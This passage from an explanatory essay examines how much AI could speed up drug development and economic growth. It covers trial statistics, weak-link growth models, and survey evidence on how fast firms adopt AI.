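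McCarty acknowledges that Amodei accepts most of these limits. They differ on what AI would do about them. Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that directs experiments and invents better methods, whereas critics often picture a program that analyses whatever data it gets. Some improvements look within reach. One salt marsh bacterium doubles every 9.4 minutes, twice as fast as *E. coli*, and McCarty thinks faster growth could take a day or two off many experiments. Cheaper DNA would let laboratories test more ideas at once, but its price has not fallen since 2020.

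### Are trials slow because drugs are weak?

Amodei thinks that much of the slowness of trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. Statistics support him on this point. For a simple comparison of two groups, with the usual error rates, a trial needs roughly

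patients per group = 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients (the standard deviation). With an effect of 0.2, each group needs 400 patients. With an effect of 0.8, it needs 25. A drug four times as strong can make do with a sixteenth of the patients, and finding 50 people is much quicker than finding 800.

Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months from start to approval. He thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a very effective drug to take about a year from start to finish, which would leave time for several rounds of improvement within a decade.

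Infections were so common during the vaccine trials that researchers soon had enough cases to compare the groups, an advantage few drugs share. Teslo objects that Amodei confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones after menopause. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way, so drug developers can predict unusually well what will work. Phase III trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with an average of about 58% for all drugs.

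Developers have nevertheless largely left the field, and only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. To show that a drug prevents fractures, researchers have to wait for fractures to happen, and these are uncommon even among people at high risk. A Phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

Osteoporosis doesn't completely refute Amodei, because a drug that prevented nearly every fracture would need a smaller trial. But a new drug often has to beat existing treatments, and the better those are, the less it can improve on them. However effective a drug is, a one-year trial can't detect a harm that appears after five years. Ageing is the extreme case, because researchers would have to follow people for decades to show that a treatment lengthens life. Amodei acknowledges that scientists might double the human lifespan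 within his 5 to 10 years without yet being able to tell.

### Faster trials and their risks

Some drugs already reach approval much faster than average. *Accelerating Drug Development* (Smith, Hart and colleagues) studied drugs that won their first approval between 2020 and 2024. The median time from the start of Phase I was about eight years, but the fastest tenth of drugs took less than 4.9 years for cancer, 4.3 for infectious diseases and 6.2 for immune diseases. If every drug needed only five years, plus one for animal tests, and ten times as many trials could run, the formula above would give 46 years of progress in a decade, just below Amodei's range.

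The fastest case they describe is sotorasib, a lung cancer drug that took 2.8 years. Amgen tested it only in patients whose tumours had a particular mutation, and expanded the first trial as soon as the drug showed promise. The FDA approved it because tumours shrank in about 36% of patients. It didn't wait to see whether patients lived longer, but required further trials to confirm the benefit.

Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Surrogates save years of development and attract investment. In a 2015 study cited by Teslo, the FDA relied on surrogates for about 92% of blood cancer approvals and about half of solid tumour approvals. Blood cancers drew 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. Drugs that receive accelerated approval based on surrogates finish clinical development about three years sooner,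 though part of that difference probably reflects better drugs.

The risk is that the surrogate improves without the patient getting better. In the late 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, expecting fewer sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. AI could help find better surrogates, but researchers still have to check them against real outcomes, which takes time and shared data. Specialists spent 12 years getting bone density accepted as a measure for osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames the delay more on scattered data, poor funding and an unclear approval route than on scientific difficulty.

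Testing a drug only in the patients most likely to benefit is another way to save time. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs matched to patients in this way were in clinical development for a median of 4.9 years, compared with 7.8 for others. The drawback is that doctors learn little about everyone else, and small trials miss rare harms. If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about one person in 100. If none of 3,000 has it, it could affect up to about one in 1,000. A regulator that accepts smaller trials has to watch for such harms after the drug is on sale, when many more people are taking it.

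Manufacturing can also delay a drug that works, particularly a treatment made from living cells. Bristol Myers Squibb expanded production of Abecma, a cell therapy for blood cancer, while trials were still running, and Abecma reached approval in about five years. The company would have lost the investment if the therapy had failed. Better predictions from AI would help because building a factory early is less risky when the drug is likely to work.

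Governments could shorten the process by changing the rules. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials, and the company then only has to notify the regulator. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA normally review a drug before the first person takes it. Teslo wants most simple drugs to follow the Australian route, with the FDA keeping the power to stop a trial. Patients would lose the FDA's review before the first dose, so the ethics boards would need more expertise in toxicology. Her estimate that Australian sites start treating patients about twice as fast comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. Starting Phase I earlier also would not shorten the two longer phases after it.

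## Why do growth models disagree about how much richer this would make us?

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) by Charles Jones, who published the idea production function. At that rate, people become about seven times as rich in a century. To become that much richer in a decade, their income would have to grow by about 22% a year.

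Some people in AI expect growth on that scale. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite Amodei's figure of 10 to 15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30% "and beyond", and an Anthropic researcher's advice to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, both economists, think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they call themselves extremely bullish on AI. They consider 4 to 5%, about twice the usual rate, a more reasonable baseline.

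They recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate this requires. At 2% a year, income rises by about 35%. Doubling it takes 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would raise income tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. Growth would also take time to pick up. If it climbed steadily from 2%, it would have to pass 7% by the fifteenth year for income to double.

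The exercise shows how extreme a double-digit growth rate is, but not that it is impossible. Our sense of what is plausible comes from living in an economy that grows by 2% a year, and a farmer in 1700 would have found even that absurd. To go beyond intuition, economists need a model of how better machines raise income.

### An economy with weak links

Computing gives us good reason to doubt that a huge gain in one ability greatly raises income. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Jones explains that people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can invert matrices very quickly.

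A step like that is a weak link. Economists have used the idea since 1993, when Michael Kremer published a model that takes its name from the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply it to the whole economy. They treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. With the tasks sorted into two groups, total output follows from:

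Y^r = a × N^r + b × M^r, where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

- Y is total output.
- M is the output of the tasks that AI takes over, and N is the output of all the others.
- a and b are weights for the importance of each group.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential and r is negative.

Now suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at the tasks in M, which account for a share s of GDP.

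1. In a competitive market, each group's share of spending equals its term divided by Y^r. For the other tasks, this means that a × N^r = (1 − s) × Y^r.
2. As M becomes infinite, M^r shrinks to zero because r is negative. Only a × N^r is left on the right-hand side.
3. The new output therefore satisfies Y_new^r = (1 − s) × Y^r.
4. Raising both sides to the power 1/r gives the result:

Y_new ÷ Y = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

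The gain is finite although the improvement is infinite. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. For cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, Jones and Tonetti take half of all pay, or a third of GDP. The formula gives these increases in GDP:

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
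| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is Amdahl's law for the case where thinking takes no time. When σ is 1, no task is essential, and the gain is infinite however small s is.

Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.3 in their March 2026 paper, but Jones has since moved to a lower value. In his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he estimates that replacing all cognitive labour, this time counted as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives that figure when σ = 0.2.

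All of these gains could be larger, because the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed and so assumes that people whose cognitive work is automated do nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double. By the same equation, the gain from automating cognitive work would then be 48% instead of 19% when σ is 0.3, and 100% instead of 50% when σ is 0.5. An accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, so the lower figures are better guides to the first few years and the higher ones to the long run.

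In this model, failures reduce output far more than improvements raise it. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) cites two figures from Jones and Tonetti. If tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%. If they become ten times less productive, output immediately falls by 68%. Both figures fit the equation when σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.3, the fall would be 39%. Neely's example of such a failure is a new router at a radio facility in Arkansas, which flooded the American aviation network with data in November 2026 and grounded flights across the country. Jones concludes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, since someone who misuses it needs to break only one link.

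### How low is σ?

The table shows how much depends on σ, which nobody can observe directly. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A review of that literature puts the average at 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. These estimates include the effect of firms handing whole tasks from people to machines, which makes substitution look easier. The elasticity between tasks, σ, should therefore be lower than these estimates.

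Their other evidence is what the economy pays for computers. Computing power has become enormously cheaper. If σ were above 1, firms would have responded by spending a growing share of their money on it. The share of income that goes to computers did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but it then fell to 3.0%. That is what a value below 1 predicts. (The series comes from data published in 2024, so it misses most of the boom in AI chips.)

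Both kinds of evidence come from machines that did a few things well. They are good evidence for a low σ if AI resembles earlier machines, but weaker evidence if a single system can switch from bookkeeping to contract law in an afternoon. Even economists who build on the same ideas use different values of σ. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, which comes from one estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and acknowledges that other estimates range from below 1 to above it. Jones's other recent paper uses 0.2, and moving from that value to 0.5 more than quadruples the formula's gain from automating cognitive work.

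### Two simulations of the future

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed set of automated tasks. In reality the set grows, and Jones and Tonetti think this has been the main source of growth since 1950. They estimate that machines improve at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Automating a task brings little benefit at first, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same, but the benefit grows as the machine improves. If American firms had automated nothing new after 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output from each unit of labour and capital combined.

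To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. Automation in private business as a whole came out at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum lead over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

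Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward in time. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They compare this cycle to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that gathers speed slowly.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of the private sector since 1950. Growth per person reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about double the actual US rate, so it is better read as an extreme case than a forecast.

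The figures have risen since March. In Jones's May 2026 slides, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the fast simulation reaches 13.0% by 2040 instead of 9.6%, and keeps accelerating after that. In the slow simulation, the figure is 2.6% instead of 2.5%. A further version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), appeared as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on November 23. Its subtitle is still "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion".

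### When does growth explode?

Economists usually call growth explosive if it is at least ten times the recent rate. In a growth model the word means that growth keeps accelerating without limit. The simplest way to see how automation could do this is a model by Joseph Zeira, which Aghion, Jones and Jones discuss in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. There σ equals 1, and long-run growth is:

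growth of income per person = g ÷ (1 − α)

Here g is the growth of underlying productivity and α is the share of tasks, weighted by importance, that machines do. If g is 1.2% and machines do a third of the work, income grows by 1.8% a year. If they do nine tenths, it grows by 12%, and the rate rises without limit as α approaches 1. Machines can help make more machines but not more workers, so each step of automation adds to growth.

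Automation has advanced for two centuries without raising growth as the simple version predicts. Aghion and colleagues explain this with a pattern that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of GDP, while slow ones, including many services, expand. Growth then depends on what is essential and hard to improve. When σ is below 1, their model can produce steady growth even if machines do nearly everything, and essential research tasks that are hard to improve can prevent explosive growth in the same way.

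Removing the last weak links changes the result completely. If machines do every task, output depends only on capital, and the economy's growth is:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that 20% of output is invested, that capital wears out at 5% a year, and that the economy produces 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. At those values, a fully automated economy would grow by only 3% a year. If machines became twice as productive, growth would rise to 11%, and after another doubling to 27%. Full automation therefore makes explosive growth possible, but only if machines keep improving. Jones and Tonetti cite Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, among others, for the possibility that AI could cause explosive growth by automating both ordinary production and research.

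Suppose instead that 5% of tasks always need a person. Automating the other 95% with infinite productivity makes the economy 3.6 times as large if σ is 0.3, and 20 times as large if it is 0.5. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. They suggest these tasks might include running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

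A third possibility is that machines get ever closer to doing everything without quite managing it. Here the outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly progress feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in human work + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ yearly growth of GDP

The automation rate, the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, is 1.7% in the slow simulation and 4% in the fast one. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1. For a population growing by 1% a year, that steady rate is Φ ÷ (1 − Φ) percent.

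Φ is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one, the "continuation of historical patterns". Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. At 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, after a transition that takes far longer than a lifetime, and at 0.90 it would reach 9%. Measurements of automation by a chatbot can't distinguish between these values of Φ, so the model provides almost no information about the very long run. It is more informative about the next few decades, because in the slow simulation the paths with and without permanent weak links are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

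### Estimates for the next few years

Estimates for the coming decade mostly don't turn on σ. The best-known low one is by Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. He calculated in May 2024 that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. 梁 (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese essay on the dispute, explains that he used a rule known as Hulten's theorem:

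gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affected 5% of the economy's work and made it 13% cheaper, the gain would be 0.65%. These inputs are invented, but the result is close to his answer. For small improvements the rule holds whatever σ is, so to predict a larger gain, even someone who rejects weak links altogether has to say which of the two inputs is too low.

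Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points to TFP growth a year, or about 7% over a decade, roughly ten times his figure. The disagreement is about how many tasks AI can do, how many firms will use it for them, and how much they will save, so asking which theory is better can't settle it.

Acemoglu's inputs look dated. He chose them more than two years ago, and AI's scores on real freelance projects have since risen steeply. That makes a small share of tasks hard to defend on technical grounds, though it could still turn out right if firms adopt AI slowly. The rule also counts only savings on existing work, so gains from new products and faster research would be additional.

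Korinek and colleagues put such inputs into one model for the years to 2030. The user chooses how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it helps with each task, how often it replaces people instead of assisting them, and how many new jobs appear. They describe three combinations and attach no probabilities to them:

- With modest change, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. This is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate.
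- With substantial change, it is 8.3% higher, in line with Aghion and Bunel and with the forecasts that banks and consultants published in 2023.
- With extreme change, it is 32% higher, and the economy is growing by 15% a year. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

Almost all of the difference between the three arises after 2027, so the economy's performance up to now is compatible with any of them.

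A country can get richer without its workers earning more. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Since 45% of an economy that is 32% larger is about 59% of the original, workers as a group would earn slightly less than without AI, and the owners of capital would get the entire gain. Pay would be 11.5% lower than without AI in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in other jobs, and almost one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed. Korinek and colleagues expect wages to catch up in the long run, once firms have built more machines and competition has brought the return on capital back down.

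The most surprising result, given what AI companies say, is that faster innovation raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all three scenarios, even the extreme one. Physical tasks still limit how much research speeds up, and a few years of faster research add only a little to the stock of ideas built up over centuries. The model also leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up, and its designers call the effect a likely lower bound.

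An effect that small is less than a normal year's productivity growth. If discovery sped up tenfold and its results went straight into production, productivity would rise by that much in a few weeks, so these scenarios don't show how compressed progress would affect income. They assume that it hasn't happened by 2030 or that its results aren't yet in use. They also exclude rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they go no further.

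Another approach infers the size of the boom from how much AI companies invest. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes one such model, in which the AI sector grows from about 3% to 8% of GDP, adding about five percentage points to GDP by 2030. This is between Anthropic's modest and substantial scenarios. Investment is useful evidence of what companies expect, since they lose money if they are wrong, but investors have often made the same mistake at the same time.

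The scenarios come from the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, and appeared two months before the company's shares began trading. Jones now works there. According to the author's note in Jones's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his journal article, Anthropic approached him after the article had reached proofs, and he became a paid employee on June 30, 2026. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* adds that he is on leave from Stanford and helps lead a group advising the Federal Reserve on productivity and jobs. The March paper and the May slides came before the move, and their message of slow gains does little to help a company that sells AI, so there is no sign that the job shaped them. The scenarios deserve more caution, especially because they give a wide range without probabilities, which doesn't commit anyone to a particular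 forecast.

### Five conditions and a bet

Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows explosive growth, and that a textbook model with innocent-looking numbers can produce it. They object that such models quietly assume five things, all of which would have to be true:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy. Office work alone is not enough.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If they spend their savings on personal care, live music or land, the slow part of the economy grows as a share of the whole, as Baumol described.
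3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it. This is far from automatic if total pay stands still, as it does in Anthropic's extreme scenario.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain. The 68% loss from breaking 1% of the economy suggests how expensive they could be.
5. AI automates research, and technology then advances explosively.

Long lists of conditions can make almost anything look unlikely. If the five were independent and each had a 70% chance, all of them would hold only 17% of the time. But they are not independent, since AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate much of research as well.

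It is also unclear whether every condition is necessary. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year with almost no contribution from innovation, because AI takes over existing work so quickly. That growth ends when there is no more work to take over, whereas Moll and Imas are mainly answering people who expect growth to continue. Their second condition seems the strongest of the five, because it restates the weak-link problem from the consumer's side. It holds even if AI can do every task that people currently find useful, since some customers will still want a human teacher or nurse.

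Moll and Imas point to a bet that American GDP per person, after inflation, will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They deserve credit for putting money on a prediction, but the threshold is generous to them. They could win the bet with growth of 12% a year, which would refute their claim that anything above 10% is extremely unlikely. Anthropic's extreme scenario has total growth of 15% in 2030, but growth per person would be slightly lower, so the bet would remain just about undecided that year.

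### What the optimists dispute

The optimists' most direct reply is that AI will soon do the jobs that are done only by people in the models. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework but predicts earlier automation. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than double the figure in Jones's newer fast simulation, because robots should match a typical human at general physical work around 2030. The data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of systems that learn many tasks at once.

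The two sides differ most on robots, and so far the evidence favours neither. The best public model's score on one robotics test more than doubled between versions, but the test was run in simulation. Jones points to self-driving cars, which still haven't replaced most drivers more than 20 years after the American government's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. A general household robot has more to learn than a self-driving car, but most of those 20 years passed before today's methods existed.

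Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, but energy, land and minerals can be weak links too. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and a low σ would then hold back even a fully robotic economy if it was short of electricity. That limit might not last as long as a shortage of workers, because people can build power stations much faster than they can raise and train more people.

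The production process itself could also change. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks can be done in new ways but never disappear. A farmer may till the soil by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor, but the soil still has to be tilled. In practice, firms sometimes eliminate a step altogether. Video shops needed clerks to reshelve tapes, but streaming eliminated that task rather than automating it. If AI helps firms redesign their work around whatever is scarce, a σ estimated from the old arrangement will be too low for the new one.

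*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest, whereas in the model new ideas improve machines in a fixed pattern across tasks. The essay also suggests that AI could raise the returns to research by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and that people may use AI to do bottleneck jobs faster without handing them over to it.

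The last suggestion has some support from radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. As Jones notes, there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only one part of the job. The argument about directed research is harder to judge. Removing bottlenecks has always been profitable, yet growth has stayed near 2% for 150 years, so the incentive alone can't speed up growth. AI would also have to make inventors much better at removing bottlenecks.

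The essay also proposes adding "digital workers" to the model as a third input beside people and machines. This would change the result less than it seems to, because an AI system that does a task without a person already counts as capital in Jones and Tonetti's equations, and firms can already buy as much capital as they are willing to pay for. The number of tasks that digital workers can do would change the result, but that is again a question of how fast automation proceeds.

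The essay acknowledges that extensions are much easier to propose than to build. Epoch AI has built a model, GATE, to connect economists' assumptions with those of AI developers. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth takes off in GATE more easily than they had expected. They contrast this with Acemoglu's forecast of less than 2% extra GDP in ten years, and put growth of more than 30% a year at the other end of the debate. Users can trace that gap to particular inputs in GATE, but they still have to supply the most important one, which is how soon machines will be able to do the tasks that only people can do now.

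## How fast do organisations put a new capability to use?

A machine that can do a job brings no economic benefit until someone uses it. The spread of a working technology through firms, professions and public bodies, which economists call diffusion, has often taken decades.

The standard example is electricity in American factories. The switch from steam began in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until around 1920, and the transition lasted into the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned shafts and belts all over the building. Most owners who electrified early replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came later, when engineers gave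 each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But to do this they often had to build a new factory while the old one still made money.

Other technologies have also spread slowly. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated in 2010 that countries had adopted them, on average, 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster. The average includes very poor countries and technologies as expensive as railways, so it is a poor guide to how fast office software will spread in Chicago. It is more relevant to Amodei's hope that new medicines will quickly reach the poorest countries.

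### A dip before the gain

New technology can even make a firm look less productive at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. A firm that adopts a technology like AI has to redesign jobs, retrain staff and tidy up its data. All of this is investment, but official statistics miss most of it, because they measure

productivity = goods and services produced ÷ hours worked

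and leave the new know-how out of the top line.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a day, and it moves ten of them off production for a year to reorganise the work. Output falls to 90 units for the same hours, so measured productivity falls by 10%. When the ten return, the new methods let everyone make 20% more. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 units to 120, although the methods improved by only a fifth. The statistics understate productivity in the first year because they don't count the reorganisation as output, and they overstate its growth in the second. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that, after accounting for hidden investment related to computers, American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

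Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, thinks some firms are in the dip now. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), that firms fall into three groups. Some have hired many people to work out how to use AI, without results so far, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not used it on any significant scale. Perhaps a tenth have found out how to use it well and become much more productive.

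The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for weak productivity statistics, but an early dip is no evidence that a gain will follow. A firm that wastes money on a useless technology has the same bad first year as one that is about to prosper.

### From a model to a changed workplace

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known recent case for slow diffusion. They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, however fast the models improve. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

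*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, application and adoption, which people often group together as "AI progress". Narayanan's slides of the same name describe four stages. Researchers develop a method or capability, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users try it, for instance by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people reorganise what they do around it, which might mean that everyone tailors software to their own needs. A high benchmark score belongs to the first stage, so it doesn't show whether a product is useful.

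Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stages to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, built by Epic, which sells patient-record software to American hospitals, looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is an excellent sign of sepsis in old records but appears only once a doctor already suspects the disease. Self-driving cars were slow to arrive because situations that nobody planned for keep arising on the road, as Prospect magazine notes in its summary of their argument.

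Such failures are hard to find in a laboratory, so organisations have to test the system in use, in small steps. That takes time even if the model is very good. The argument is strong for hospitals, cars and power grids, but it applies much less to advertising, programming or ordinary office work, where people can usually correct a mistake the next day. For those, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on the argument that people's habits and company procedures change slowly.

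*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That seems right. The word "normal" combines the question of how fast AI spreads with the question of whether it resembles past technologies. AI could take 20 years to spread and still do things that no earlier machine did.

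### Why AI might spread faster

Factory owners needed motors, wiring and often a new building before electricity helped them much, but AI runs on computers, phones and networks that firms already have. Even Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who expects only a modest boost from AI, told Info-Tech Research Group that people can download it and use it straight away. They can also instruct it in plain language, so they don't need a course first.

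*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use at work and at home. The 2024 survey found that people had adopted generative AI at work about as fast as they had adopted the personal computer. When use at work and at home were combined, adoption was faster than for either the personal computer or the internet.

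AI may also be able to do part of its own installation. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), points out that extending AI from one isolated task to a complete workflow takes reliable and often costly integration into a firm's own systems. Much of that work is writing software, moving data and drafting instructions, which AI agents increasingly do. But agents cannot settle which department gives up control of its data, or persuade a manager to accept a smaller team, and the reorganisation of the electric factory involved many such problems.

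New firms might not have to reorganise at all. A company that starts in 2027 with AI doing most of its work has no old procedures to protect, and it can take customers from companies that do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that younger firms were already more likely to use AI. But a start-up still needs capital and customers, and in law or medicine a licence too. This route is also hard to observe early, because surveys of existing firms, including this one, leave out firms that have not been founded yet.

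Amodei thinks diffusion will be fast but not instant. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark sounds more cautious. He expects the technology to progress very fast, but told NPR, in *A new Anthropic model*, that "diffusion of the technology will likely be more challenging than people think".

### A quarter of businesses, or three quarters?

The US Census Bureau sends a short survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that the figure was about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau started asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Under the new wording, a bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could answer yes.

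With the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a chart in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys at a time and found 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, up from around 30% in February, and 23.3% among those with fewer than five. The next figures may not be comparable, because since October 19 the bureau has followed an executive order and asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this used to be called AI.

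New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only reluctant users remain. On the simplest such curve, the logistic,

ln(users ÷ non-users) = k × (years since half had adopted)

where k measures the speed and ln is the natural logarithm. In the Census data, the ratio of users to non-users rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in a little under 11 months, so k is about 0.5. If it stays there, half of American businesses will use AI around the end of 2028, and 90% in 2033. David put electric motors at just under 5% of factory power in 1899 and about half some two decades later, which makes k about 0.15.

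By this measure, AI is spreading more than three times as fast as electricity did. But the comparison favours AI, because a business counts as a user if it used AI once in a fortnight, whereas a factory that got half its power from electric motors depended on them.

Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI. The share was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of individuals, in which about 41% used generative AI for work.

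| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2025 | US businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | about 17% of firms |
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | US businesses | the same | about 25% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | US individuals | generative AI for work | about 41% of workers |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | senior executives in four countries | any technology on a list, including robotics | 69% of firms, 78% in the US |

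The definition of AI accounts for part of the gap. The executives chose from a list that also included older forms of machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Only 41% of firms used language models to generate text, the kind of AI most people now have in mind. Lists also remind respondents of uses they might otherwise forget to report. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* suggests that the Census survey's single general question misses a lot of use that a European survey picks up by asking about eight specific technologies.

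It is also unclear what the 78% measures. Yotzov and colleagues present it as a share of firms, but TechInformed, reporting on Allen's note, describes it as the share of the labour force at firms that have adopted AI. These can differ widely. If one firm has 910 employees, nine others have ten each, and only the big one uses AI, adoption is 10% of firms and 91% of workers. The Fed's other explanations, as TechInformed lists them, include how much use a respondent thinks worth mentioning, what the respondent knows about colleagues' habits, and the wish to give a respectable answer. An executive may therefore miss chatbot use by the sales team, or report use where there is none.

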